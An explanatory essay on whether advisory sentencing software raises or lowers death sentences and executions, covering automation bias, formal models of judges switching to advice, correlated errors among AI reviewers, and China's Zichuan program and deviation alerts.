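# Software advice in death-penalty sentencing and its effect on executions

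## How death sentences are decided and where software can advise

Capital punishment is the execution of a person by the state as the sentence for a crime. According to Amnesty International's *Death Sentences and Executions 2025* (2026), 113 countries had abolished it for all crimes by the end of 2025, and 17 countries carried out executions that year. Courts, including some in legal systems that impose the death penalty, have begun to try software in sentencing. Some programs propose a sentence, and others score how dangerous a defendant is. An advisory system is sentencing software whose output goes to a judge who can legally decide otherwise.

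Nobody appears to have directly measured whether software advice raises or lowers the number of executions, so an answer has to come from related evidence. To interpret that evidence, readers need to know something about how death sentences are decided and how often they end in execution.

### From charge to execution

A capital case is a criminal case in which the law allows a death sentence. Few crimes qualify. In the United States, the most common capital offence is first-degree murder with at least one aggravating factor, according to the federal statistics in *Capital Punishment, 2023* (Snell, 2025). An aggravating factor is an element of the crime, listed in statute, that allows a death sentence. International law sets further limits, described in *The death penalty from the perspective of the prohibition of torture* (Tidball-Binz, 2026), a report by the UN's special rapporteur on executions.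 Only crimes of extreme gravity involving intentional killing qualify, and courts may never impose death on pregnant women or for offences committed under the age of 18. Restrictions also protect new mothers and people with severe mental or intellectual impairments. States do not always respect these limits. Amnesty International recorded at least three executions in 2025, one in Iran and two in Saudi Arabia, for crimes allegedly committed before the defendant turned 18.

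If the court convicts, someone must choose between death and a lesser sentence. Higher courts then hear an appeal or review the case, and clemency is possible before the execution. Clemency is usually a commutation, which replaces the death sentence with a lighter one such as life imprisonment.

The case of Nidal Hasan, a former US Army major, went through all these stages. Hasan shot dead 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in November 2009. A court-martial convicted him of premeditated murder on 23 August 2013 and sentenced him to death five days later, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Carries Out Lawful Sentence of Condemned Prisoner Nidal Hasan* (2026). The Supreme Court refused to review the case in March 2025, and the president approved the sentence on 2 October 2026, according to JNS's *Fort Hood terror attacker executed by firing squad*. A firing squad executed him on 5 December 2026,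 more than thirteen years after he was sentenced.

Most capital cases do not go straight from sentence to execution. Five men took part in a Miami bank robbery in 1992 in which a police officer died. One received life imprisonment in a plea deal and the other four received death sentences, according to WLRN's *Florida is set for its 21st execution this year* (2026). Appeal courts overturned two of the four death sentences, a third man is still on death row, and the state executed the fourth, Ricardo Gonzalez, in December 2026. *Florida executes the 40th person on death row* (Perry, 2026) reports that a jury first voted 7–5 for Gonzalez's death, an appeal court reversed the sentence, and he was sentenced to death again after a new jury voted 8–4.

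National figures show the same attrition. By Snell's count, 88 people left death row in the United States in 2023. States executed 24, courts overturned the conviction or sentence of 34, and the other 30 died of natural or other causes. No governor commuted a death sentence that year, but clemency can affect far more prisoners than any single court can. In November 2026, California's governor moved to commute the death sentences of 548 prisoners, according to Sada El-Balad's *41 إعداماً في أمريكا خلال 2026.. فلوريدا تتصدر وتراجع التأييد للعقوبة*. That is more than twenty times the number of new death sentences nationwide in 2025.

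### Who chooses the sentence

In most American states with the death penalty, a jury must vote unanimously for a death sentence. Only Florida and Alabama accept a divided vote, as Perry notes, and judges in a few states could once override a jury's recommendation. In China, professional judges, sometimes sitting with lay assessors, choose the sentence, and a higher court reviews it. In Japan, three judges and six citizens deliberate together on serious crimes and decide by a majority that must include at least one judge. In Taiwan, following a recent court ruling, the judges must be unanimous both at trial and on appeal, according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Question of the death penalty* (2025).

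In some countries, the law makes death mandatory for certain crimes, so the court cannot choose another sentence. Tidball-Binz notes that the UN's Human Rights Committee regards mandatory death sentences as arbitrary. Malaysia abolished them in July 2023 and then resentenced prisoners already on death row, which cut the number at risk of execution by more than 1,000, the UN Human Rights Council reports. Where the sentence is mandatory, advice about it cannot change it. Software could still affect the outcome, but only earlier in the case, when prosecutors pick the charge or the court weighs the evidence of guilt.

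These arrangements also determine who sees a program's output. A Chinese judge can read it on a screen while deciding the sentence, but under present practice a risk score would have to reach American jurors through a witness or a lawyer's argument, which the other side can attack in open court. Evidence about one setting therefore needs some care when applied to the other.

### Where software can enter

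A program can compare the recorded facts of a case with past judgments and suggest a sentence. It can also list similar cases with their outcomes and leave the judge to draw the conclusion. Even then, whoever defines "similar" has a good deal of influence over what the judge takes to be normal. If the program matches cases by number of victims and type of weapon, and ignores childhood abuse or mental illness, the list will tend to make death sentences look more common than they are for defendants with strong mitigating evidence.

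A risk assessment instrument uses recorded facts, such as age and earlier convictions, to estimate the chance of future offending or violence. It does not assess what punishment the defendant deserves. How much the score matters depends on the law. Where dangerousness is a factor in choosing between life and death, a high score is close to a recommendation for death.

Software can also draft the judgment itself, and its advice may then be hard to recognise as advice. A Georgia murder case is an example, although it was not capital and the sentence was life imprisonment. Hannah Payne, convicted in 2023, asked the trial court for a new trial. A prosecutor used AI to draft a brief opposing her, and the brief cited precedents that do not exist. The judge rejected Payne's request in an order that quoted substantially from the brief, as SAN's *A prosecutor used AI in a legal brief* describes. Georgia's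 Supreme Court justices noticed nine suspect citations, suspended the prosecutor from practising before them for six months, and told the lower court to reconsider. Two trained lawyers had missed the invented citations, though either could have looked them up. One case cannot show how common this is, but it does show that AI-written text can end up in a court order without any judge choosing to consult AI.

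In law, the software only advises, because the judge signs the judgment and may reject the program's recommendation. In practice, the line between advice and decision depends on how often judges depart from the recommendation. If they almost never do, the program may in effect be determining sentences, or the judges may be reaching the same decisions independently. A program built to reproduce what judges usually do will match most of their decisions even if no judge ever reads its output. A high rate of agreement is therefore weak evidence of influence unless we also know what the same judges would have decided without the software.

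### Automation bias and anchoring

Psychologists have names for two ways in which advice can sway someone who is free to ignore it. The first, automation bias, is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it as one otherwise would. For example, a driver might follow satellite navigation past a clearly visible "road closed" sign that they would have obeyed without the device.

Anchoring is the tendency of people's judgments to shift toward a number or proposal they saw first. Someone who sees a used car advertised at $9,000 will usually offer more than someone who sees the same car advertised at $7,000, even though both know the seller made up the figure.

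Anchoring and automation bias are easy to confused because a program that suggests a sentence could produce both at once. But a prosecutor's demand can anchor a judge just as well, and a judge who avoids automation bias by reading every page of the file may still finish close to the first proposal. Anchoring is easiest to picture with prison terms, where a judge can move from ten years towards twelve. The choice between death and life has no such scale. A proposal of death probably acts more as a starting point, so the judge looks for reasons to reject death when the law would have required reasons to impose it.

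Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. One is following wrong advice, which researchers call an error of commission. This happens if, for example, a clerk enters another man's robbery conviction under the defendant's name, the program suggests death partly on that basis, and the judge adopts the suggestion without opening the criminal record.

The other error is an error of omission, in which the judge misses something because the program did not flag it. For example, the program might give no warning about mental capacity, and the judge might take that to mean there is no problem, even though school reports in the file show a severe intellectual disability that ought to rule out execution. Omissions are harder to detect afterwards. A study that counts how often judges depart from the program's recommendations will not find them, because the program made no recommendation on the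 point.

Either error can make a death sentence more or less likely. It becomes less likely, for example, when a judge wrongly follows a suggestion of life imprisonment or overlooks an aggravating factor that the program missed. Evidence that judges suffer from automation bias therefore does not by itself show that more people will be executed. That depends on what the software recommends and what the judges would have done without it.

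### The question, and why it is hard to answer

The relevant comparison is between a court that uses the software and the same court, hearing the same cases, without it. The comparison should cover both how many people are sentenced to death and how many are executed, because these numbers can change separately, as Amnesty International's figures for 2025 show.

| Country | New death sentences, 2025 | Executions, 2025 |
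|---|---|---|
| China | state secret | state secret; believed to be thousands |
| Egypt | 492 | 23 |
| India | 128 | none recorded |
| Iran | no reliable count | at least 2,159 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 |
| Singapore | 2 | 17 |
| United States | 23 | 47 |

If software had led Indian judges to pass twenty more death sentences in 2025, India would most likely still have executed no one that year. In a country that carries out most of its death sentences, twenty more would probably lead to more executions.

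Amnesty International recorded 2,707 executions worldwide in 2025, up 78% from 1,518 the year before and the highest total since 1981. Iran carried out 80% of them. The total excludes the thousands of executions that Amnesty believes China carried out. The United States had executed 41 people in 2026 by 5 December, just over half of them in Florida, according to Sada El-Balad. It executed 25 people in 2024 and 98 in 1999, the modern peak.

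Hardly any of the recent rise in American executions reflects current court decisions. Florida executed one person in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 21 so far in 2026. WLRN attributes the surge to death warrants signed by the state's governor, most of them for people sentenced decades ago. If Florida's courts had adopted sentencing software in early 2025, comparing executions before and after would have shown a large increase unrelated to the software.

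Death sentences are a better outcome to study, but they are rare. The Death Penalty Information Center, a research organisation in Washington, counted just over 50 capital trials in the United States in 2025. Of the juries that had to choose between life and death, 56% rejected death and 14 unanimously chose it.

Suppose a coin toss decided, in each of 50 trials, whether the people choosing the sentence saw a program's advice, and 44% of the trials without advice ended in a death sentence. With 25 trials in each group, chance alone could easily push the two rates about 28 percentage points apart. The experiment would therefore probably miss a rise from 44% to 54%, even though a rise that size would be a grave matter. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 770 trials, or roughly fifteen years of American capital cases at the 2025 pace.

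Waiting for executions takes longer still. According to Snell, prisoners executed by American states in 2023 had spent an average of 279 months on death row, or a little over 23 years. At that pace, someone sentenced to death in 2026 would face execution around 2049, long after the court had replaced the program that advised it. By then, appeal courts, governors and changes in the law would all have affected the outcome.

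Secrecy is the obstacle in China. With thousands of cases a year, China would have the numbers that American researchers lack, and its courts are among those that have tried sentencing software. According to the UN Human Rights Council, the UN has urged governments since 1989 to publish how many people they sentence to death and execute, and how many sentences end in reversal or clemency. China treats these figures as a state secret, and Amnesty International stopped publishing its own estimates in 2009 because the Chinese authorities misrepresented them. Outside researchers therefore cannot make the comparison, though someone inside the court system might be able to.

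## Theory: how advice a judge may ignore can change the number of executions

Software advice changes a sentence only if it differs from what the judge would otherwise have chosen and the judge follows it. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, build a formal model of judges on this idea. In their model, a judge has a default decision for every case and follows a recommendation that differs from it with some probability.

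Raji and Liu had bail decisions in mind and used one probability for both directions. For death sentences it helps to use two, because a judge may be readier to follow advice to spare someone than advice to condemn them, or the reverse. That gives a simple formula:

change in death sentences = (A × share who switch to death) − (B × share who switch to life)

A is the number of cases in which the judge alone would choose life and the software recommends death. B is the number in which the judge alone would choose death and the software recommends life. "Life" here means any sentence short of death.

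### A worked example

Here is an example with invented numbers. In 1,000 capital cases, judges deciding alone would impose 200 death sentences. The software recommends a life sentence in 50 of those 200 cases and a death sentence in 80 of the other 800. Judges and software therefore agree in 870 cases and disagree in 130.

Suppose judges switch to the software's advice in 30% of disagreements, whether it recommends death or life. Then 24 defendants who would have received life receive death, 15 who would have received death receive life, and the number of death sentences rises by 9. If judges instead switch in 10% of the disagreements where the advice is death and 60% of those where it is life, the number falls by 22. The table shows three other possibilities.

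| Share who switch to death | Share who switch to life | Death sentences added | Death sentences removed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| 30% | 30% | 24 | 15 | 209 |
| 10% | 60% | 8 | 30 | 178 |
| 60% | 10% | 48 | 5 | 243 |
| 100% | 100% | 80 | 50 | 230 |

The software in this example is harsher than the judges, since following it in every case would produce 230 death sentences. Introducing it can still reduce the total if judges are more than 1.6 times as likely to switch towards life as towards death (80 divided by 50). The total can also exceed what either the judges or the software would produce alone, as the 243 in the fourth row shows. So knowing whether a program is harsher than the judges it advises isn't enough to predict whether it will raise or lower the number of death sentences.

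Knowing how often judges and software agree is also not enough to tell whether the advice raises or lowers the number of death sentences. With 30% switching in each direction, the final sentence matches the recommendation in 909 cases. With 10% switching in one direction and 60% in the other, it matches in 908. A court that published only its agreement rate would report 91% in both scenarios, although the number of death sentences rises in one and falls in the other.

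The net change also understates how many people the software affects. The software changed the sentences of 39 defendants to produce a net rise of 9. Real risk scores may also push decisions in opposite directions for different defendants. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports suggestive evidence that one score made a bail judge more lenient towards women and harsher towards men whom it classed as risky.

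### Why judges might follow one kind of advice more than the other

One reason is that going against advice can harm the judge personally. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a judge who can make two mistakes: jailing a defendant who would not have offended, with a loss of c₁, or releasing one who goes on to offend, with a loss of c₂. Without advice, the judge does best to jail anyone whose chance of offending is above c₁/(c₁ + c₂), which is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad.

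The judge may also face an extra penalty, d, only when they release someone against a recommendation to jail and turn out to be wrong. The cut-off then drops to c₁/(c₁ + c₂ + d). If d, c₁ and c₂ are equal, the cut-off is one third, so the judge jails a defendant with a 40% chance of offending whom they would otherwise have released. This holds even if the judge has already taken account of everything the recommendation reveals about the defendant. An equal penalty for wrongly jailing someone against a recommendation to release would raise the cut-off in those cases to two thirds. If the two penalties differ, so will the shares in the formula.

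In a capital case, a judge may risk more by ignoring the software's advice in one direction than in the other, depending on whom the judge has to worry about. A judge who spares a murderer against the advice may face angry voters, while one who imposes death against it may face an appeal court. Evidence from bail shows pressure in both directions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and went back to normal soon afterwards. But *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) found that lenient recommendations made Kentucky bail judges more lenient. Albright's explanation is that whoever designed the recommendation takes some of the blame for a bad outcome, so a judge who follows it has less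 to fear.

I would expect the same judge's shares to change over time as well, and the model gives reasons to think so.

According to Raji and Liu, judges may follow software advice more as they see it more often, and less when the software calls too many people high-risk or after they see it make mistakes.

A pilot can understate the effect of advice if judges follow it more often when more of their cases come with it. Suppose a judge follows advice at a base rate of 10%, plus 0.4 percentage points for every 1% of cases that come with advice. In a pilot that gives advice in half the cases, the judge follows it 30% of the time. Once every case comes with advice, the figure is 50%, and the increase in the worked example is 15 death sentences instead of 9. Raji and Liu simulated this problem with data from a real bail experiment. Changing only how they spread the advice among judges altered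 the estimated effect up to tenfold for one group of defendants and hardly at all for another.

Judges' loss of trust in the software is unlikely to protect defendants in capital cases. Judges must first find out that the software was wrong, and they may not learn that a death sentence was a mistake until decades later, if ever.

All these shares may be small in practice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review of research on judges who are given risk scores, *Man and Machine* (2026), found at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. If judges switched in only 5% of disagreements, the total in the example would rise by one or two.

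### Advice in one direction only

One-way advice can move a case from death to a lesser sentence but never towards death. In the worked example, a one-way program would recommend life in 50 cases and make no recommendation in the other 950. A is then zero, so the formula can only give zero or a negative number. If judges follow 30% of the recommendations, death sentences fall from 200 to 185. If judges ignore them all, the total stays at 200. Florida has a similar rule for juries. A judge may reduce a jury's recommendation of death to life but may not change a recommendation of life to death.

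McLaughlin and Spiess provide some support for one-way advice. In their model, when going against one kind of recommendation has worse consequences for the judge, the designer should generally issue that recommendation less often. They also find that a program can improve decisions by giving no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain. One-way advice goes further, because it withholds every recommendation of death, even when the prediction is highly certain.

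The guarantee holds only if judges infer nothing from the absence of a recommendation. A judge who knows that the program flags doubtful death sentences may take the lack of a flag as a sign that the sentence is sound. Suppose judges therefore sentence to death 20 defendants whom they would have spared, after some hesitation, without the program. The total is then 205, which is higher than it would have been without the one-way advice.

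### What the formula leaves out

Under the formula, software does no harm when it agrees with the judge. That is correct if "the judge alone" means the judge's final decision after all reflection, but researchers can rarely observe that decision. In an experiment, they may instead ask for a judge's first view, show the recommendation and ask again. A judge who at first leans towards death might reconsider over the following days, but learning that the software also recommends death could prevent this. McLaughlin and Spiess give the example of a doctor who feels more justified in a risky decision when the algorithm agrees.

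Suppose that in 20 of the 80 cases in A, the judge first leans towards death but would settle on life without the software. If the software's agreement keeps the judge at death in 16 of them, and judges switch to death in 30% of the other 60, the software adds 34 death sentences instead of 24. The experiment would miss the 16 because the judge's first and last answers were both death. This effect can also lower the total, because the software's agreement can keep a judge at life who would otherwise have changed to death.

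A judge may also feel less responsible for a decision that the software supports. *Computer Says No* (2021), an article about responsibility in organisations that use such software, describes how mental shortcuts lead people to hold automated systems responsible for outcomes. This could make it easier for a judge who finds it hard to condemn anyone to death to impose a death sentence, and easier for a judge who privately favours a life sentence but fears criticism in the press to impose that instead.

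Holding judges accountable may not solve this. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites research in which social accountability reduced automation bias, and suggests that this matters for elected officials such as judges. But the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study more often followed advice to detain when voters were watching, and defendants' misconduct changed little. Having to explain a decision to someone who has read the file is probably quite different from defending it in an election campaign.

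Finally, judges may follow only the advice that suits them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite experiments in which judges and jurors showed confirmation bias, favouring evidence for what they already believed. Suppose the judges in the example are divided into a severe half and a lenient half. Severe judges will account for most of the cases where the judge favours death and the software recommends life, say 40 of the 50. Lenient judges will account for most of the opposite disagreements, say 60 of the 80. If each half follows advice that suits it 50% of the time and other advice 10% of the time, the severe judges impose 6 more death sentences than before and the lenient judges 1 more, which widens the gap between them.

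### From death sentences to executions

A death sentence leads to an execution only if it survives review. Suppose the reviewing court used to reverse 20% of death sentences, so that 160 of the original 200 stood. After the software is introduced, trial judges impose 209 death sentences and the reviewing court reverses only 10%. About 188 now stand, 28 more than before. About 7 of those 28 come from the trial courts' extra sentences, and the other 21 from weaker review.

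Weaker review can also offset a drop in death sentences at trial. In the version of the example where death sentences fall to 178, a 10% reversal rate leaves about 160 standing, the same as before the software. If half of all standing sentences ended in execution, 188 standing sentences would lead to 94 executions, compared with 80 before the software.

A reviewing court may reverse fewer sentences if it uses the same software as the trial court. If a program overlooks evidence of intellectual disability in one file out of ten, two such programs whose mistakes are unrelated would both overlook it in one file out of a hundred. But running the same program twice on the same file will usually give the same result, so the second check adds almost nothing. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows this mechanism in tests where one language model graded another's answers. The grader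 marked wrong answers as correct when it had made the same mistake itself.

Buying the second program from a different company may not help much. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had AI models choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with trusted answers. They estimate the number of independent opinions among n AI judges as n/(1 + (n − 1)r), where r is the average correlation between the judges' errors. Ten AI judges, made by giving five models two different prompts each, counted as about 3.5 independent ones. Three leading models from different companies were right more than 90% of the time on one set of questions, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. By this formula, two courts using programs that similar would get about 1.3 independent opinions in total. The study did not use legal cases, so the exact figures may not apply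 to courts.

The same problem can arise in proportionality review, where an appeal court compares a death sentence with the sentences in similar cases. If both courts use the same program to find similar cases, the sentence will look normal on appeal for the same reason it looked normal at trial.

A reviewing court might also defer to the recommendation without running any software. American federal judges consult sentencing guidelines, which suggest a range of prison terms and have been advisory since 2005. Merchant (2025) describes the ranges' "gravitational pull" on sentences, which probably exists in part because appeal courts may presume a sentence within the range to be reasonable. The usual justification for this presumption is that the judge and the commission that wrote the guidelines have reached the same answer. But if the judge chose the sentence because the guidelines suggested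 it, there is only one opinion. Sentencing software could create the same problem, and trial judges who wanted to avoid reversal would have a reason to follow it more often.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) make a serious case for shared software in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, arguing that most objections to it fail. In their main example, 100 people apply for 90 jobs, and ten go without whether or not the employers all use the same algorithm. They also point out that bias may be easier to find and correct in one algorithm than in many. However, they accept that if everyone above a fixed score gets a job, a variety of algorithms gives each applicant more chances. Capital appeals are more like this second case, because there is no quota for reversals and one successful appeal can save a prisoner's life.

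Hedden and Raghavan also accept that a single algorithm loses the benefit of combining different judgments, unless its designers build several algorithms into it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) had already proved that a group can make worse decisions overall when everyone adopts the same algorithm, even if that algorithm is the most accurate one for each member alone. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) found in tests on standard datasets that systems trained on the same data were more likely to reject the same individuals. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) argues that courts might similarly all miss the same extenuating circumstances, but does not test this.

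Software could also strengthen review if the appeal court used a different program, designed only to search the file for mitigating evidence that the trial court missed. If that raised the reversal rate to 30%, about 146 of the 209 death sentences would stand, fewer than before either court had software.

### Does consistency mean fewer executions?

One argument for sentencing software is that it makes judges more consistent, which should spare people whom an unusually harsh judge would have condemned. But greater consistency can also lead to death sentences for people whom an unusually merciful judge would have spared.

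Suppose the same 1,000 cases fall into two groups. In 800 less serious cases, judges without advice impose death 10% of the time, which makes 80 death sentences. In 200 very serious cases, they impose it 60% of the time, which makes 120. Then suppose a program recommends whatever most judges do in each group, and every judge follows it. All 800 defendants in the first group receive life and all 200 in the second receive death. Sentencing is now consistent within each group and the total is still 200 death sentences, but 80 fewer defendants in the first group are sentenced to death and 80 more in the second.

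Small changes to the starting assumptions give very different totals. If judges had imposed death in 15% of the less serious cases and 40% of the very serious ones, they would again have imposed 200 death sentences, but the program would have recommended none. If a designer set the program to recommend death for any type of case in which judges impose it more than a third of the time, all 200 very serious cases would end in a death sentence.

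The most consistent rule of all is a mandatory death sentence, and Malaysia spared many prisoners by abandoning it.

Outside death-penalty cases, some sentencing reforms have been followed by harsher sentences and others by more lenient ones. Congress created the federal guidelines partly to make sentences more consistent, and a review by the U.S. Sentencing Commission describes an increase in the certainty of imprisonment in the years that followed. The same reform abolished parole, so greater consistency was not the only change. Edwards, Rushin and Colquitt (2019) examined 221,934 Alabama sentences in *The Effects of Voluntary and Presumptive Sentencing Guidelines* and found that voluntary guidelines coincided with a drop of about seven months in the average sentence and smaller differences between judges.

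Some federal crimes have no sentencing guideline of their own, so judges either borrow the closest one or sentence without any. Merchant compared hundreds of such cases and found that sentences without guidelines were usually harsher, and varied more, for the same kinds of offence. Merchant adjusted for severity and criminal history, but the cases in which judges did not borrow a guideline may still have been worse in ways the data did not record.

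These results probably differ because the guidelines were set at different levels. Alabama's commission wrote its recommendations to shorten sentences and reduce differences between judges. A program trained on past death sentences is not aimed at either goal unless its designers make it so.

In Alabama, voluntary sentencing guidelines had their clearest effect on judges of moderate severity. The strictest judges changed their sentencing most after 2013, when the state made the guidelines presumptive for many non-violent offences, so judges needed a recognised reason to depart from them. If capital judges behave the same way, voluntary advice to choose life will have the least effect on the judges who impose the most death sentences.

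Consistency also depends on which facts the program compares. Harry Blackmun, a US Supreme Court justice, argued in 1994 that the death penalty could not be both consistent and fair to the individual. *Questioning Blackmun's Thesis* explains that guideline systems typically use a limited number of variables. If a judge would have spared a defendant because of childhood abuse, a program that does not record the abuse will treat the lighter sentence as inconsistent and recommend death.

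## Reports from courts: sentencing software in China and Malaysia

The Zichuan District Court in Zibo, a city in eastern China's Shandong province, adopted sentencing software to achieve this kind of consistency. In 2003 it began working with a Beijing company on a program that proposes a sentence for each case. By September 2006 the court had used the program in more than 1,500 criminal cases, and it covered about 100 offences, including robbery, rape, murder and crimes against state security, according to Reuters' *Justice at the click of a mouse in China*.

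Chinese developers had completed a sentencing program as early as 1993, as Guo and Yang note in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in China’s Criminal Justice System* (2025). But it was Zichuan's program that made news abroad, where at least one writer took it to mean that computers would condemn people to death.

### How the Zichuan program worked

A judge typed in the details of the crime and any mitigating circumstances, and the program immediately returned a sentence. The judge could impose a different sentence if the case had unusual features, according to AFP's *Software Does The Job Quicker For Chinese Judges* (2006).

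*刑事政策之量刑思辯*, a Taiwanese article about the program by 劉 and 劉, describes the case of a man who wounded someone with a blade and then surrendered to the police. The judge entered that the man had caused an injury, and the program gave six months for intentional injury. When the judge entered the surrender, the program subtracted 1.8 months, leaving 4.2 months. The process took three minutes.

The starting terms and the deductions came from past judgments. According to 劉 and 劉, the court sorted more than 1,300 finished cases into 11 types of crime, such as theft, bribery and robbery, and recorded the facts and the sentence in each. The 11 types are hard to reconcile with the 100 offences that Reuters reported. The court may have expanded the program between its launch in 2004 and the press reports of 2006, or the program may have used past cases for some offences and only the criminal code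 for the rest.

In the wounding case, surrender cut the sentence by 30%. A death sentence cannot be reduced by a percentage, so a program that handled capital cases would need a separate rule for when mitigating facts are enough to replace death with a prison term. That rule would be the most important part of the program, but the press reports about Zichuan do not mention one.

The court's chief judge, Wang Hongmei, said it used the software to stop people receiving different penalties for the same crime and to prevent abuses by corrupt or badly trained judges. Such abuses were a common complaint at a time when many Chinese judges had no college education.

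The claim about corruption is weaker, because the judge still enters the facts. A bribed judge could falsely enter that the defendant had surrendered, and the shorter sentence would look like a neutral calculation. At best, the program makes this slightly riskier by leaving a record that someone could compare with the case file.

Some Chinese newspapers called the program a farce that showed the court's laziness and doubted that it would reduce corruption. 劉 and 劉 worry that judges would come to depend on it and that it could not fit the punishment to the individual. *Sentencing and computation of punishment* objects more fundamentally that a sentence should express society's final evaluation of the offender and the crime, which a calculation cannot do.

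The complaint about laziness is close to a charge of automation bias, but nobody reported how often Zichuan's judges departed from the program's proposals. Reuters noted that its source, a Hong Kong newspaper, did not say how large a part the software played. Chinese rulings often come from trial committees of judges and Communist Party officials, so the person using the software may not have chosen the sentence.

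### Did computers decide death sentences?

Details in both wire reports show that the program was advisory, although AFP opened by saying that software was "handing down sentences automatically". Reuters described the program as helping with prison sentences. Neither report mentions a death sentence.

The day after the Reuters story, Thomas (2006) wrote in *Chinese computers to decide death sentences*, on a computer hardware site, that a machine would now determine punishments, including "putting someone to death". Thomas also wrote that the software would soon go to all provincial courts and would probably reach every court in China, but Reuters had reported only that more courts in Shandong would adopt it. Thomas seems to have inferred that the program must propose executions because it covered murder, and Chinese law allows death for murder and 67 other charges.

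This reasoning is flawed because the Zichuan court had no power to sentence anyone to death. China has four levels of court: district and county courts at the bottom, then intermediate courts, provincial high courts and the Supreme People's Court. The Criminal Procedure Law requires an intermediate court to try any case that could end in life imprisonment or death. A district court can try a murder only if the expected sentence is a fixed prison term, for example because the circumstances are relatively minor.

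So none of the 1,500 cases in Zichuan could have ended in a death sentence from that court. Thomas's headline was wrong about the program as it stood in 2006, but it could have become true if an intermediate court had installed the same software.

The program might still have affected a capital case indirectly. A district court must send a case up to the intermediate court if it thinks the defendant deserves life imprisonment or death. A very severe sentence proposed by the software might have made a district judge more likely to send the case to that court, which could impose death, but no report describes this happening.

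### How China reviews death sentences

Chinese courts can impose two kinds of death sentence. One leads to execution once the Supreme People's Court approves it. The other is suspended for two years and normally becomes life imprisonment if the prisoner commits no serious intentional crime in that time. Advice that moves a judge from immediate execution to a suspended sentence therefore reduces executions about as much as advice that moves a judge from death to prison.

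In *故意杀人罪死刑裁量机制的实证研究*, a study of how Chinese courts sentence murderers, 王 (2017) found that judges probably work by subtraction. If the victim died, they start from a death sentence and drop it only if there are enough mitigating facts. If they keep it, they start from immediate execution and suspend the sentence only if there are enough mitigating facts. 王 argues that courts should instead work by addition, starting from a suspended death sentence and requiring specific aggravating facts for immediate execution.

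A program that copies judges who work by subtraction, starting from execution and moving away from it for mitigating facts, will tend to propose execution whenever its record of a case is incomplete. It cannot count the defendant's mental illness as a reason against execution if nobody enters it or the program has no field for it. Under the method that 王 prefers, a missing mitigating fact would do less harm, because the program would propose a suspended sentence unless someone entered an aggravating fact.

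After an intermediate court imposes a death sentence, the provincial high court hears the appeal, or reviews the sentence if nobody appeals. The case then goes to the Supreme People's Court, which can approve the execution or refuse and send the case back.

Final approval of death sentences was once less strict. A 1979 law gave the Supreme People's Court the power to approve all of them. In September 1983, during a campaign against crime, the court handed that power to the provincial high courts for murder, rape, robbery, bombings and other serious threats to public safety, as Sun Yat-sen University's *判处死刑立即执行案件的复核程序* explains. The court that heard an appeal in a murder case could then also give final approval for the execution.

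CECC's *Supreme People's Court Maps Future Judicial Reforms*, a summary by a US government commission on China, reports that the court later planned to take back the power to review all death sentences and recruited staff to handle the extra cases. The change took effect on 1 January 2007, less than four months after the Zichuan program made the news, so, as with Florida's death warrants, a before-and-after comparison of executions in Shandong could not separate the program's effect from that of the change in review. A trial judge's mistake now leads to an execution only if two higher courts fail to correct it, and the second is in Beijing, further from local pressure.

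### From similar cases to deviation alerts

Later Chinese systems propose a sentence to the judge, and some also inform the judge's superiors when the judge's sentence is unusual.

The software systems in Chinese courts grew out of a change in how courts supervise judges. For many years, Chinese judges needed a superior's approval before they could issue a judgment. The Supreme People's Court ended this practice because it invited interference, but then worried that unsupervised judges would rule inconsistently. It therefore required judges to search for similar cases before deciding, as The Diplomat's *Why Are Chinese Courts Turning to AI?* describes. If a judge's ruling conflicts with earlier ones from the same court or a higher one, the court's president and the head of the judge's division should step in.

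Software makes it practical to apply this supervision to every case. In *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, Luo studied the newer systems through fieldwork and documents. A provincial high court described the change to Luo as a move from "person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person". A judge must first look at similar cases that the system selects, and court authorities, rather than the law, often define what counts as similar. If the judge's draft judgment then differs from earlier rulings or internal guidelines, the system issues a deviation alert, and some systems also propose a correction. The judge must justify the difference to the court's leadership before going ahead.

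The high court of Jiangsu province has a system that compares the sentence in the judgment with the one it predicted. It calculates a deviation ratio and issues a warning when the ratio passes a fixed threshold, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *China* (2025). For example, if the threshold were 30% and the system predicted five years, a sentence of seven years would set off a warning because it is 40% above the prediction, while a sentence of six years would not because it is only 20% above.

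A death sentence has no length, so a court cannot apply the ratio to it directly. A court that wanted alerts in capital cases would have to give death an arbitrary value, such as 50 years, or treat any difference between death, suspended death and prison as a deviation. By choosing a value, the designers would decide how easily a merciful sentence triggers a warning. If death counts as 50 years and life imprisonment as 40, a judge who chooses life when the system predicts death is 20% below the prediction and gets no alert. If death counts as 100 years, the same sentence is 60% below the prediction and the judge has to explain it.

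Deviation alerts put a different kind of pressure on a judge from the penalty in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, which applies only when the judge departs from the advice and turns out to be wrong. Here the judge has to explain every flagged departure, including the correct ones. Let c₁ be the loss from wrongly imposing death, c₂ the loss from wrongly sparing someone, and k the cost to the judge of explaining a departure. Let p be the judge's estimate of the chance that death is the legally correct sentence. The judge then does best to impose death in these circumstances:

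- when the system predicts death, if p is above (c₁ − k)/(c₁ + c₂)
- when the system predicts a lesser sentence, if p is above (c₁ + k)/(c₁ + c₂)

If c₁ and c₂ are both 10 and k is 2, the cut-off is 40% when the system predicts death and 60% when it predicts a lesser sentence. Without alerts, it would be 50% in both cases. If giving an explanation is worse for the judge than making a mistake, the judge follows every prediction, however wrong it seems.

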